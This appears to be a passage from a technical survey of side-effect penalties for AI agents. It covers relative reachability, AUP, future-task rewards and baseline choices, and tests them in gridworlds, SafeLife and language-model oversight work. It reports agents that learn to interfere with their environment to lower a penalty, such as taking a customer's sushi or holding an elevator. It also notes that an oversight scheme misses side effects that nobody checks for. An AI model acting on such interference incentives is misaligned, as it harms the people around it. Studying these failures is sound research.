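The last term is the decrease-only summary function from the general formula. Its equally weighted average over all states is the relative reachability penalty d. The average future-task value is therefore the average of V′ minus d, where V′ depends only on the baseline state.

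The example of the robot that catches a falling cup but breaks a lamp gives the following numbers, with a discount factor of 0.9 and each of the three goals equally likely to be the next task:

| Goal | V′ (baseline) | V (actual) | min(V, V′) | max(V′ − V, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Switch on the lamp | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Fill the cup | 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
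| Average | 0.57 | 0.543 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

As expected, 0.57 − 0.27 = 0.30.

The basic reward, without the reference agent, also fits the formula. It depends on the average of V, and V = V′ − (V′ − V), so it corresponds to the formula without a summary function. In this example, that version gave a deviation of 0.027 (0.57 − 0.027 = 0.543). The basic reward gives the robot 0.243 for saving the cup, which equals the absolute measure's penalty for the same action. The version with the reference agent neither rewards nor penalizes the robot for saving the cup.

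In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, found it encouraging that a more principled starting point led to similar results. Krakovna told AXRP that she also found this reassuring, and that she saw the paper more as a better foundation for existing methods than as a new method.

### Two differences that remain

Shah also compared the two rewards term by term and found that they differ in two ways even without randomness. One is how they weight a side effect over time. The relative reachability penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues originally defined it, applies in full at every step. If finishing the task ends the episode, the penalty stops too, so the agent has an extra reason to finish quickly.

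Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.99, and a robot has to break an egg at its first step, which causes a deviation of 0.1 from then on. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the relative reachability penalty totals 0.96 if the omelette takes 10 steps and 1.82 if it takes 20. The future-task reward falls by 0.10 in both cases, because its weights have the same sum however long the task takes.

The pressure to finish can even favor a more damaging route. If a shortcut finished the omelette in 10 steps instead of 20 but raised the deviation to 0.15, relative reachability would penalize the shortcut by 1.43 and the careful route by 1.82. The future-task reward would instead fall more for the shortcut, by 0.15 compared with 0.10 for the careful route.

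The other difference is the extra term, the average of V′. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the agent's actions can't change the baseline state at a given time step, so Shah concludes that the term doesn't affect which policy is best.

For the inaction baseline, this conclusion needs a qualification if the world changes by itself and the agent influences when its task ends. Suppose that milk in the kitchen will turn sour at step 10 whatever the robot does, and that goals requiring fresh milk add 0.1 to the average of V′ until then. At γ = 0.99 and β = 1, a robot that finishes at step 5 collects the whole 0.1, but one that finishes at step 20 collects only about 0.01. The robot therefore has some reason to hurry again. This fits the idea behind the reward, since starting the next task earlier leaves time to use the milk.

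With the stepwise inaction baseline, the extra term gives the robot an incentive to interfere. This baseline state depends on everything the agent did before its last action, so once the robot has caught the cup, the cup is whole in the next baseline state too. If the robot stays three steps away from filling it, both V and V′ are 0.729, which adds 0.243 to the average future-task value at every later step. If the cup had broken, both would be 0. Relative reachability gives no penalty at those later steps in either case, since V′ − V is 0, but the future-task reward keeps rewarding the robot for having saved the cup. For the same reason, it would reward a robot in a restaurant for taking food away before a customer could eat it.

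The definitions in the paper by Krakovna and colleagues exclude this combination. As another reviewer pointed out, the definitions require a baseline policy that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The paper uses and recommends the inaction baseline because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects.

### How much of the formula the next task explains

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) generalizes the idea from reaching single states to any later objective. In its model, the agent starts out uncertain about what its designer wants, and the designer reveals the true reward function after a random delay. If the chance of this happening is p at each step, the agent does best until then by maximizing a weighted sum of two averages over the possible reward functions: the average reward of its current state, with weight 1 − p, and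 the average value it could attain from there once it knew the objective, with weight p. The paper describes the 2020 future-task reward as approximately a special case.

This mixture can be rewritten as a reward with a penalty. The agent receives the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the average of V′ − V, where V′ is the value of the state that inaction would have led to. The weight on the penalty therefore depends on how soon the designer expects to correct the agent. A designer who expects to do so after about 100 steps would set p to 0.01, which gives a weight of about 0.0101.

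This result uses the plain difference V′ − V, so gains cancel losses, as in the basic future-task reward. The baseline V′ is also optional and could come from any fixed policy, because subtracting a term the agent can't influence doesn't change what it should do. The prospect of a later task therefore explains why an impact measure should use attainable values, but doesn't justify preferring one baseline or counting only losses. Turner and colleagues accordingly call the choice of baseline and summary function "more of an art than a science."

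In the 2020 paper, those choices come from the reference agent, which Krakovna and colleagues added to prevent interference. Preventing interference doesn't determine the summary function either. In a deterministic world, an absolute penalty with the inaction baseline would also make doing nothing the best policy for an agent with no task, because its deviation from the baseline would be 0. The match with relative reachability is therefore weaker support for that measure than it first appears. The match also depends on the rule that the agent gets no credit for arriving before the reference agent.

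Turner and colleagues also tested whether an impact penalty keeps an agent ready for a change of objective. They let agents act for ten steps in a gridworld, replaced the objective with a random one and added up the reward from before and after the switch. In the room with the crate from their earlier experiments, an agent trained with AUP scored higher than an ordinary one for 780 of 1,000 random objectives. In a room where the agent could bump into a pacing human, the AUP agent scored higher for only 493, with a median difference close to zero. They don't know why the results differ between the two rooms.

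### Random transitions

The link to relative reachability depends on fixed distances. Suppose that a robot takes an elevator to the next floor, which takes one step or three with equal chances. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of this goal is (0.9 + 0.729)/2 = 0.8145. Now suppose that the robot has done nothing so far, so that it and the reference agent start from identical states. The algorithm simulates the two trips separately. Both take one step in a quarter of cases, and in the other three quarters at least one of the agents takes three. The joint value is therefore

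0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.729 = 0.772

If the derivation still held, the answer would be 0.8145, because V and V′ are equal. The actual answer is 0.043 lower only because of chance.

A different summary function can't fix this. If the elevator's one-step trip had a probability of 9/19 instead of 1/2, the elevator would have a value of 0.81, the same as a staircase that always takes two steps. The joint value for two agents would be 0.81 at the staircase but 0.767 at this elevator. Since V = V′ = 0.81 in both cases, no function of the two values, including any function of their difference, can produce both joint values.

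Naiff and Goel rewrite the joint value in a way that shows what it does depend on. Since max(N, N′) = N′ + max(N − N′, 0), it equals

E[γ^max(N − N′, 0) · γ^N′]

The expression is based on how many more steps the agent needs to reach a goal than the reference agent does, and it gives more weight to goals close to the baseline state. Relative reachability averages over chance to get each value before comparing the values. The order of averaging and comparing makes no difference in a deterministic world, which is the only case for which Naiff and Goel claim equivalence.

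In the elevator example, the future-task reward also gives the robot an incentive to interfere, even with the reference agent. Suppose the robot can hold the elevator on its floor, which keeps everyone else waiting but means its trip always takes one step. The reference agent's trip still takes one or three steps, and the joint value for this goal rises from 0.772 to 0.8145. Relative reachability does not create this incentive, because its penalty for this goal is 0 whether or not the robot holds the elevator.

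Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover random environments. In their example, a human walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the human alone in those cases and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over both possibilities can't capture this distinction, so they suggest comparing the agent with what would have happened under the same chance events. In a simulator, this means running both agents with the same random seed, the number the program uses to generate chance events. In the elevator example, the two trips would then take equally long if the robot did nothing. The joint value would be 0.8145, and holding the elevator would no longer raise it. Krakovna told AXRP that she didn't find this solution very satisfying, because it is unclear how to apply it in the real world, where there is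 no seed to reuse.

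## Counting one goal or many, tested on a box pushed into a corner

Measuring impact over many goals takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to learn a value function for each goal. The older idea of preserving only the ability to return to the starting state requires learning just one value function.

There is a good argument for this. Suppose that rewards are never negative. An agent that can return to its starting state in N steps can then do whatever its designers later want from there. Its value for any goal is therefore at least γᴺ times what it was at the start. At γ = 0.99, an agent that needs ten steps to return loses at most 10% of that value. Turner proves a bound of this kind in his dissertation, but he notes that an agent often can't keep its starting state reachable. Many tasks require an action that the agent can't undo, and the argument no longer applies after such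 an action.

### Three sets of experiments

Most of the evidence on this and the formula's other choices comes from three studies. All three used gridworlds whose designers knew in advance which behavior they wanted.

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with eight deviation measures. These were versions of relative reachability, attainable utility and a single-goal measure called unreachability, with and without discounting and with either summary function where these choices applied. They trained an agent with each of the 24 penalties using tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores one value for each state-action pair. Each agent acted at random at first, explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. A perfect simulator supplied the effects of doing nothing. The results are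 averages over 20 runs, using the best of eight values of β for each penalty. They are scaled so that 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is the undesired behavior.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with three altered versions of it, with relative reachability and with an ordinary Q-learning agent. Two of their five worlds test for damage, one to a crate and one to a human, and the other three involve an off switch, a vase on a conveyor belt and a moving pallet. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. They used values for 30 random auxiliary rewards, which another agent, "model-free AUP", had learned over 6,000 episodes. Model-free AUP was also in the comparison, but acted without a model. Each agent scored 1 for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, a penalty it wasn't told about, so completing the task with the side effect scored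 worse than doing nothing.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues compared agents that had no auxiliary reward, a reward for reversibility, or the future-task reward with or without the reference agent. They counted side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, in 10 runs for each exact agent and 50 for each neural-network agent. Every exact agent ended up with the best possible policy for its reward, which the researchers had computed separately, so any damage an exact agent caused came from its reward and not from a failure to learn.

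### Two ways to push a box

All three studies include a world from the AI Safety Gridworlds suite in which a box blocks the agent's way. The following room of eleven open squares has this structure, with A for the agent, X for the box, G for the goal and # for walls:

```
######
# A###
# X  #
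##   #
### G#
######
```

The agent can push the box but can't pull it. The shortest route to the goal takes five steps and begins by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A seven-step route goes around to the left and pushes the box to the right.

The agent can only partly undo the push to the right. It can walk around the box and push it back to its old square, but the box then blocks the only passage to the upper left of the room, with the agent on the wrong side. After either route, the agent cannot return to the exact starting state.

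*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the actual state s to the baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Here R is reachability, as in relative reachability. With the starting state as the baseline, R is 0 after either push, so both pushes have the maximum deviation of 1. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to take the longer route.

Unreachability is the general formula with a single goal, reaching the baseline state, with a weight of 1. The value of that goal is R(s′; s′) = 1 from the baseline and R(s; s′) from the actual state. Since the difference is never negative, the decrease-only and absolute functions give the same result.

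The reversibility reward, which is the future-task reward with the starting state s₀ as its only task, has the same weakness. Its formula is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · R(s; s₀) = β · D(s) · (1 − d(s; s₀))

This is 0 after either push. As Krakovna and colleagues put it, the agent loses the same auxiliary reward whether it breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire.

With one goal for every state, the two pushes come apart. From the start, the agent can bring about 60 arrangements of itself and the box:

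| Arrangement | From the start | After pushing right | After pushing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in its old square, agent in the upper left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Box in its old square, agent on the other side | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Box one square to the right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Box in the corner below | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Box stuck in one of three other places | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 47 | 10 |

Without discounting, relative reachability is 13/60 = 0.22 for the push to the right and 50/60 = 0.83 for the push into the corner. With a large enough β, that difference outweighs two extra steps.

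### What the agents did

In the 2019 experiments, an agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every move. Krakovna and colleagues found that unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three. Each penalty used its best β, so a poor choice of β is unlikely to explain unreachability's failure.

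Turner's group got matching results for penalties with many goals. Their ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner and, in the other damage world, ran into a pacing human. Relative reachability and every version of AUP avoided both, and changing the baseline or summary function made no difference in either world. But Turner's group didn't include an agent that only tried to preserve its starting state, so the comparison between one goal and many comes from the two studies by Krakovna's group.

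The 2020 study added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues report these average numbers of side effects per episode:

| Auxiliary reward | Vase on the path | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
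| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward works in the vase world because the agent can walk around the vase and still return to its starting state. In the coin puzzles, the agent loses this reward when it collects the first coin. With none of this reward left to lose, it then pushes the boxes against the walls, as an agent with no auxiliary reward does.

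The neural network was less reliable, and its results worsened as the puzzle grew. It caused 22% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent in the box world, 27% with two boxes and 35% with three. The exact agent could not run with three boxes but caused no side effects in the two smaller worlds, so the network's side effects there come from errors in its value estimates or from the settings used with it. These settings included a lower discount factor and a looser rule for β, which let the agent give up as much as 10% of its task reward. Krakovna's group still saw "some promise" in the approximation.

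### Sensitive to size, but not in proportion

Krakovna and colleagues object that unreachability gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability improves on this, but less than one might expect.

Suppose a room contains many vases and every combination of whole and broken vases is a separate state. Breaking one vase makes half of these states unreachable, breaking a second removes half of the rest, and so on. After k vases are broken, the undiscounted deviation from the original room is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore about twice the penalty for breaking one.

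This matters when a task requires breaking things. If a robot has to break ten eggs for an omelette, it has already lost 99.9% of the combinations. Also breaking a vase loses only another 0.05%, so the robot has hardly more reason to be careful than under the reversibility reward.

Either of two changes to the formula would help. One is to express each loss as a share of what the agent could still have attained, as AUP does when it divides by SCALE. With these goals, breaking the vase would then count as a loss of one half, no matter how many eggs the robot had broken. The other is to use one goal per object, such as having vase 7 whole, instead of one goal per state. Every broken object would then add the same amount to the penalty, but somebody would have to tell the agent what the objects are, which is a step that using all states was attractive for avoiding.

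### Taking the differences goal by goal

Even with many goals, a gain can hide a loss if a designer adds up the values before comparing them. In the example of the saved cup and the broken lamp, adding first left a difference of only 0.027.

This is also why a penalty on lost empowerment could miss the destroyed sushi. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state. Mutual information is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity provides about another. In a deterministic world, the actions fix the outcome, so mutual information is highest when the agent spreads its choices evenly over all the outcomes it can reach. Its empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach within a chosen number of steps.

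An example with two vases, adapted from an appendix by Krakovna and colleagues, shows what this leaves out. A shelf is about to fall on vase 2. The robot holds the shelf up but breaks vase 1 while doing so. In the baseline, vase 1 is whole and vase 2 broken, and in the actual state it is the other way around. From either state, the robot can leave things as they are or break the remaining vase. That makes two reachable states, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both cases and a penalty on the reduction would be 0. Relative reachability goes through the four possible states one at a time:

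| State to reach | From the baseline | From the actual state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 2 whole | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 1/4. The total reachability is 2 in both columns, so the measure detects the broken vase only because it truncates the differences before adding them.

Researchers also disagree about whether to reward or penalize empowerment. Krakovna's group considers rewarding it, because an agent that protects its options avoids irreversible damage. Amodei and colleagues had considered minimizing it, because an agent with more control tends to have larger side effects. Turner objects that empowerment depends too abruptly on the number of steps the designer chooses to count. For example, if the agent loses the key to a storeroom six steps away, its empowerment over five steps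 doesn't change, but its empowerment over ten steps may fall sharply. With a discounted value, losing the key counts a little less for each step to the storeroom, with no sudden cutoff.

### How many goals are enough

The eleven-square room gives some idea why AUP needed only about five random auxiliary rewards in the crate world.

Suppose each of the 60 arrangements gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about the long run. Its value for this reward function is then the highest reward it can reach and keep. This is the highest of 47 random numbers after the push to the right, and the highest of 10 others after the push into the corner. The push to the right leaves the agent better off whenever the largest of all 57 numbers is among the 47, so a single random reward function ranks the two pushes correctly with probability 47/57, or about 82%. The average over five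 such functions ranks them correctly about 99% of the time.

A single goal chosen at random from the 60 arrangements would also do fairly well in this room. The agent can still reach 47 of them only if it pushes the box to the right, and 10 only if it pushes the box into the corner. It loses the other three either way, including the starting state. The reversibility reward therefore fails here partly because its goal is the starting state, and not just because it uses a single goal.

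Exact states become much worse goals as the world grows. Take the robot that has to break ten particular eggs. If a designer picks one combination of whole and broken eggs at random as the goal, the chance that all ten are broken in it is 1 in 1,024. In every other case, making the omelette puts the goal out of reach, and from then on the goal gives the agent no reason to be careful. A goal with *graded* reward, which gives partial reward for coming close, can still discourage further damage, because each additional piece of damage can lower the best result that remains.

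Krakovna and colleagues define a graded form of reachability for large state spaces. The agent receives e^(−δ) in each state, where δ is the distance between that state and the target under some similarity measure. Exact reachability is the special case in which every other state is infinitely far from the target.

With this change, even the starting state can work as the only goal, depending on δ. If δ is the number of squares by which the box is out of place, the agent can get back to a value of 1 after pushing right, but to at most e⁻¹ = 0.37 after pushing the box into the corner. If δ also includes the agent's distance from its starting square, the agent can reach at most 0.37 after either push. After pushing right, it can either put the box back and be stuck two squares from where it started, or leave the box one square off and go back there itself. The second option is no better than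 what it can do with the box in the corner. The single goal therefore works only if the designer has decided that the box's position matters and the agent's doesn't.

### One goal in SafeLife

The most striking result for a single goal comes from SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent moves around, creates or destroys cells for reward, and can easily wreck green patterns that its reward ignores. The worlds have billions of states instead of dozens. Wainwright and Eckersley, who designed SafeLife, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

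A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported that AUP avoided many side effects there with a single randomly generated reward function. Turner's dissertation gives the details. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The experimenters then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to describe each view of the grid by a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the value function for that reward, then trained on its task with the penalty.

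The measure of damage was how far the green patterns ended up from what they would have become without the agent. Compared with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty, AUP caused these amounts of damage:

| Task | Damage relative to no penalty |
|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% |
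| Remove red cells | about 75% |

On the third task, AUP also earned 11% more task reward than the unpenalized agent, but on the second it earned less. An agent with a crude penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value did less damage than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but it lost more of its reward and usually earned nothing on the third.

The autoencoder had learned the auxiliary reward from views of the same worlds, so "randomly generated" describes that reward only loosely. Another version came closer to testing an arbitrary goal by using a random weighted sum of a coarse picture of the grid as the auxiliary reward. It cut the damage by 48% on the third task but only slightly on the other three. So some arbitrary goals help, but a goal that reflects the structure of the world seems to help more reliably.

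In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife the agent did poorly with more than two. This surprised Turner, who leaves it as an open question. He suspects that one reward is enough because destroying patterns lowers the attainable value for most goals at once. That would explain why a second goal adds little, but not why four or eight should do worse. The SafeLife agents also had to estimate their values with neural networks, so the number of goals was not the only difference between the two studies. The gridworld figure of five therefore gives little guidance for other environments.

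### Penalties of this kind for language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents has mostly looked for side effects during evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), for example in test environments where a second language model simulates the real tools. When training does penalize an agent's conduct, the designers may specify the forbidden conduct themselves. In *RLVP* (2026), agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks lose reward for breaking stated rules that require them, for example, to read something before changing it and not to repeat a request that someone has just refused. Violations fell to nearly zero while the agents kept a high success rate, but such a penalty covers only the rules that the designers list.

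*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses AUP's sum over many goals. It counts an action as safe only if the action leaves a broad set of auxiliary objectives essentially unaffected, and it extends the penalty to agents that see only part of the state.

An experimental version comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace AUP's value functions with arbitrary scores. An agent proposes several actions, among them a cautious one such as deferring to a human, and a group of overseers scores each proposal. The overseers can be smaller language models or simple rules. The penalty for action a, compared with the cautious action a₀, is

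Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent takes the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ · Δ. As in AUP, the differences stay separate. If one overseer scores an edit to a program 0.3 lower than deferring and another scores it 0.3 higher, the penalty is 0.6, although the average score hasn't changed.

This is a value-difference measure only if the scores estimate what the agent could still achieve after the action. An overseer that judges whether an action looks polite or follows a convention measures something else. Using an overseer's scores avoids computing optimal values for a language-model agent, which is hardly possible.

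Overman and Bayati also adjust the penalty's weight, λ, while the agent is working. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. For example, with α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one violation. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, this method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward, and violation rates were close to the targets. In a modified version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with harmful aims.

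With this method, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight in advance, but something has to recognize each violation after it happens. An action whose side effect nobody thought to look for would count as harmless and lower λ.

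## Comparing with the start or with inaction, tested on sushi on a conveyor belt

In the box room, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. The choice between them matters only when something other than the agent also changes the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested this choice in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the first version of their paper. In their test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent can push the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square, but its task doesn't require this.

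An agent is interfering if it takes the dish away to reduce its penalty. The test is therefore meant to show whether the penalty itself creates an incentive to interfere. According to the Future of Life Institute's account of the experiment, an agent with no penalty should behave correctly here.

### Why the starting state favors taking the dish

Suppose the belt has three squares and the customer eats the sushi after the third step. A robot can push the dish onto a side table, and from there back onto the last square of the belt. Ignoring the robot's position, this world has five states: the dish is on square 1, 2 or 3, the dish is on the side table, or the sushi has been eaten.

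The starting-state baseline compares each state with the dish on square 1, from which all five states are reachable. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, only one state is reachable, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 4/5 = 0.8. If the robot has put the dish on the side table instead, three states are reachable and the penalty is 2/5 = 0.4. The robot can therefore halve its penalty by taking the customer's food, which also reduces the penalty by the same amount at every later step.

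With the inaction baseline, the comparison after the third step is with a world in which the robot has taken three no-ops. The customer has eaten the sushi in that world too, so only one state is reachable from it. The robot can also reach that state from the side table, by pushing the dish back onto the belt. Neither outcome involves a loss:

| Measure | Robot takes the dish | Customer eats the sushi |
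|---|---|---|
| Starting state, decrease-only or absolute | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Inaction, decrease-only | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, absolute | 0.4 | 0 |
| Starting state, unreachability | 1 | 1 |

The stepwise baseline also gives no penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because a no-op at the last step would not have stopped him.

The two summary functions differ in how they treat a robot that does take the dish. The absolute function penalizes it for the two extra states it can reach. The decrease-only function gives it no reason either to take the dish or to leave it alone. This difference showed up in the 2018 experiments, where Krakovna and colleagues found that in a small fraction of episodes, the agent with relative reachability and the inaction baseline accidentally pushed the dish off the belt with its first two steps. It then had no incentive to put the dish back.

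### What the agents did

The 2018 sushi world had no task reward, so the penalty alone determined what the agent learned. For the 2019 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues added a goal that the agent could reach in the same number of steps with or without taking the dish. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, meaning the agents took the dish. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, both scored close to 1. The agent without a penalty, which had no reason to prefer either route, scored 0.8.

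The unreachability measure avoided interference even with the starting-state baseline, but *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these results, says this was "arguably, for the wrong reason". The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so it received the maximum penalty of 1 at every step. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artifact of the gridworld. Even after pushing the dish off the belt, the agent could not get the dish back to the start of the belt while also being in the right place itself.

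The first version of the experiment supports her reading. It included an agent with a similar penalty, based on how hard it was to return to the starting state, and that agent did take the sushi. This suggests that in the earlier layout an agent that saved the dish could still get back to the start, or at least had a better chance of it. Preserving only the starting state therefore doesn't prevent interference in general.

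Turner and colleagues found the same problem in another world, where a pallet moves toward a human and stops if the agent gets in its way. They intended it as a small version of a factory in which a robot should not impede the workers. Of the seven agents they compared, only AUP with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. AUP let it pass when using the inaction baseline or its usual stepwise baseline. These three agents differed only in their baseline, so the difference in behavior is easier to attribute to the baseline than it would be in a comparison between whole methods.

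In the sushi world of 2020, the route that interferes with the dish is longer than the direct route to the goal. An agent with no auxiliary reward therefore has a reason to leave the sushi alone, and any agent that takes it must be doing so for the sake of the auxiliary reward. Krakovna and colleagues report these average numbers of interferences per episode:

| Auxiliary reward | Exact values | Neural network |
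|---|---|---|
| Future tasks, no baseline policy | 1 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, with baseline policy | 0 | 0.05 |

Without the baseline policy, which here takes only no-ops, the exact agent detoured to take the sushi in every episode. In the worlds with vases, boxes and coins, the number of side effects was the same with and without the baseline policy. Adding the baseline policy therefore removed the interference without weakening the protection against side effects, at least in worlds where only the agent causes change.

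The starting-state baseline is easier to obtain than the inaction baseline, because the designer already knows the starting state, whereas the agent has to simulate or learn what happens when it does nothing. The older safety methods that use the starting state work well as long as the agent is the only source of change and its task doesn't require anything irreversible.

Other ways of preserving options can cause interference too. Krakovna and colleagues point to safety methods that require the agent to be able to return to a known safe region. If another agent makes that region unreachable, the first agent is penalized, so it has a reason to interfere. Rewarding empowerment also gives the agent a reason to keep the sushi. In a deterministic world, a designer could fix this by counting only states reachable from the inaction baseline, but they found no easy way to extend this to states reachable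 only some of the time.

### A definition of interference

Krakovna told AXRP that for a while the sushi example was all she had, because she found it difficult to describe exactly what interference was. The 2020 paper gives a definition. It assumes that the agent should depart from the baseline policy only to complete its task. To find out whether an auxiliary reward creates any other reason to depart from it, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to 0 everywhere and compare policies by the auxiliary reward alone:

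W(π) = E[Σ_T γᵀ · r_aux(s_T)]

Here s_T is the state after T steps under policy π. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy has a higher W than the baseline policy. An agent can have this incentive and still never interfere, if its task reward outweighs the auxiliary reward.

The same test works for a penalty if −β · d replaces r_aux. With the inaction baseline and no randomness, doing nothing keeps the deviation at 0, so no policy can do better. An agent that does nothing under the starting-state baseline receives a penalty as soon as the customer eats the sushi, and a policy that prevents this may receive a smaller one.

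The baseline policy represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or good. If a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, an agent that lets it fall has caused no side effect by this definition. In the 2018 experiments, the sushi and vase worlds differed only in that the agent received a reward for removing the vase. An agent with this kind of impact measure therefore depends on its task reward to determine which events to prevent.

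A bad default can also hide damage the agent does itself. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car. If doing nothing would lead to a crash, the inaction baseline contains a wrecked car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it. They suggested comparing with a fail-safe policy that follows the road smoothly, but someone has to design such a policy for each task.

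### The two-state example

The smallest example of an interference incentive has two states. In x₀ the sushi is on the belt, and in x₁ the customer has eaten it. From x₀, one action lets the customer eat and the other holds the dish back for a step. No action leads out of x₁. The baseline policy is always to let the customer eat.

The future task is either to be in x₀ or to be in x₁, each with probability 1/2. Let γ = 0.9. From x₀, the first task has a value of 1 and the second a value of 0.9, since the agent can reach x₁ one step later by letting the customer eat. From x₁, the first task is impossible and has a value of 0, and the second has a value of 1.

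Both policies receive the same auxiliary reward in the starting state. After that, each step has a weight of 1 − γ = 0.1, and the discounts 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 9. The rest of W is therefore 0.9β times the average value of the two tasks. If the agent lets the customer eat, this is

0.9β · (0 + 1)/2 = 0.45β

If it holds the dish back forever, it gets

0.9β · (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.855β

Holding the dish back earns nearly twice as much as letting the customer eat, because it delays the second task by only one step, whereas letting the customer eat makes the first task impossible.

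The incentive doesn't depend on the two tasks being equally likely. If F(0) and F(1) are their probabilities, Krakovna and colleagues show that holding the dish back is better whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

At γ = 0.9, this holds if the chance that the next task needs the sushi is more than 1 in 11. At γ = 0.99, a chance of more than 1 in 101 is enough. So a designer can't rely on a sensible choice of future tasks to remove the incentive.

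With the reference agent, each task counts at the smaller of the agent's value and the reference agent's value. The reference agent has followed the baseline policy and is in x₁ from the first step on, where the values are 0 and 1. An agent that lets the customer eat is in the same state and still gets 0.45β. For an agent that holds the dish back, the value of the first task falls from 1 to 0, because the reference agent can't do that task. The second task keeps its value of 0.9, so the total is

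0.9β · (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.405β

Letting the customer eat is now better, but only by 0.045β, the value lost by reaching x₁ one step late. At γ = 0.99, the difference is only about 0.005β. The reference agent thus removes the agent's reason to take the sushi but gives it almost no reason to leave the sushi alone. If the dish stood on the shortest route to the goal, the agent would have little reason to walk around it.

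### Why the result holds in every deterministic world

The argument from the example works for any number of states and tasks. After T steps, let Nᵢ be the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal of task i from its current state, and N′ᵢ the number the reference agent would need from the baseline state. The value of a policy π without any task reward is then

W(π) = Σ_T γᵀ (1 − γ) β · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ)

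The larger of Nᵢ and N′ᵢ is at least N′ᵢ. Since γ is less than 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller number, so

γ^max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ) ≤ γ^N′ᵢ

The right-hand side depends only on the baseline state, which the agent cannot influence. It is therefore an upper limit on every term in the sum under any policy. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so Nᵢ = N′ᵢ and every term equals its upper limit. No other policy can have a higher W, so there is no interference incentive.

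The proof weights every step by 1 − γ, so it covers only tasks that never end. In the future-task reward, the final state of a task has a weight of 1, so the robot in the kitchen had a reason to finish before the milk turned sour. That reason can count as an interference incentive under the definition, even though the robot only hurries and does nothing to the milk.

The definition also considers only an agent with no task, so it leaves out reactions that an agent provokes by doing its task. Suppose a robot's work takes it past a customer, who is amused and picks up a dish he would otherwise have let go by. In the inaction baseline the robot never came past, so the dish is still there. The missing sushi therefore counts as the robot's effect, and the robot can lower its penalty by taking the dish from the customer. The stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to do this, because once the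 customer has the dish, he would eat the sushi even if the robot stood still.

### When chance decides what would have happened

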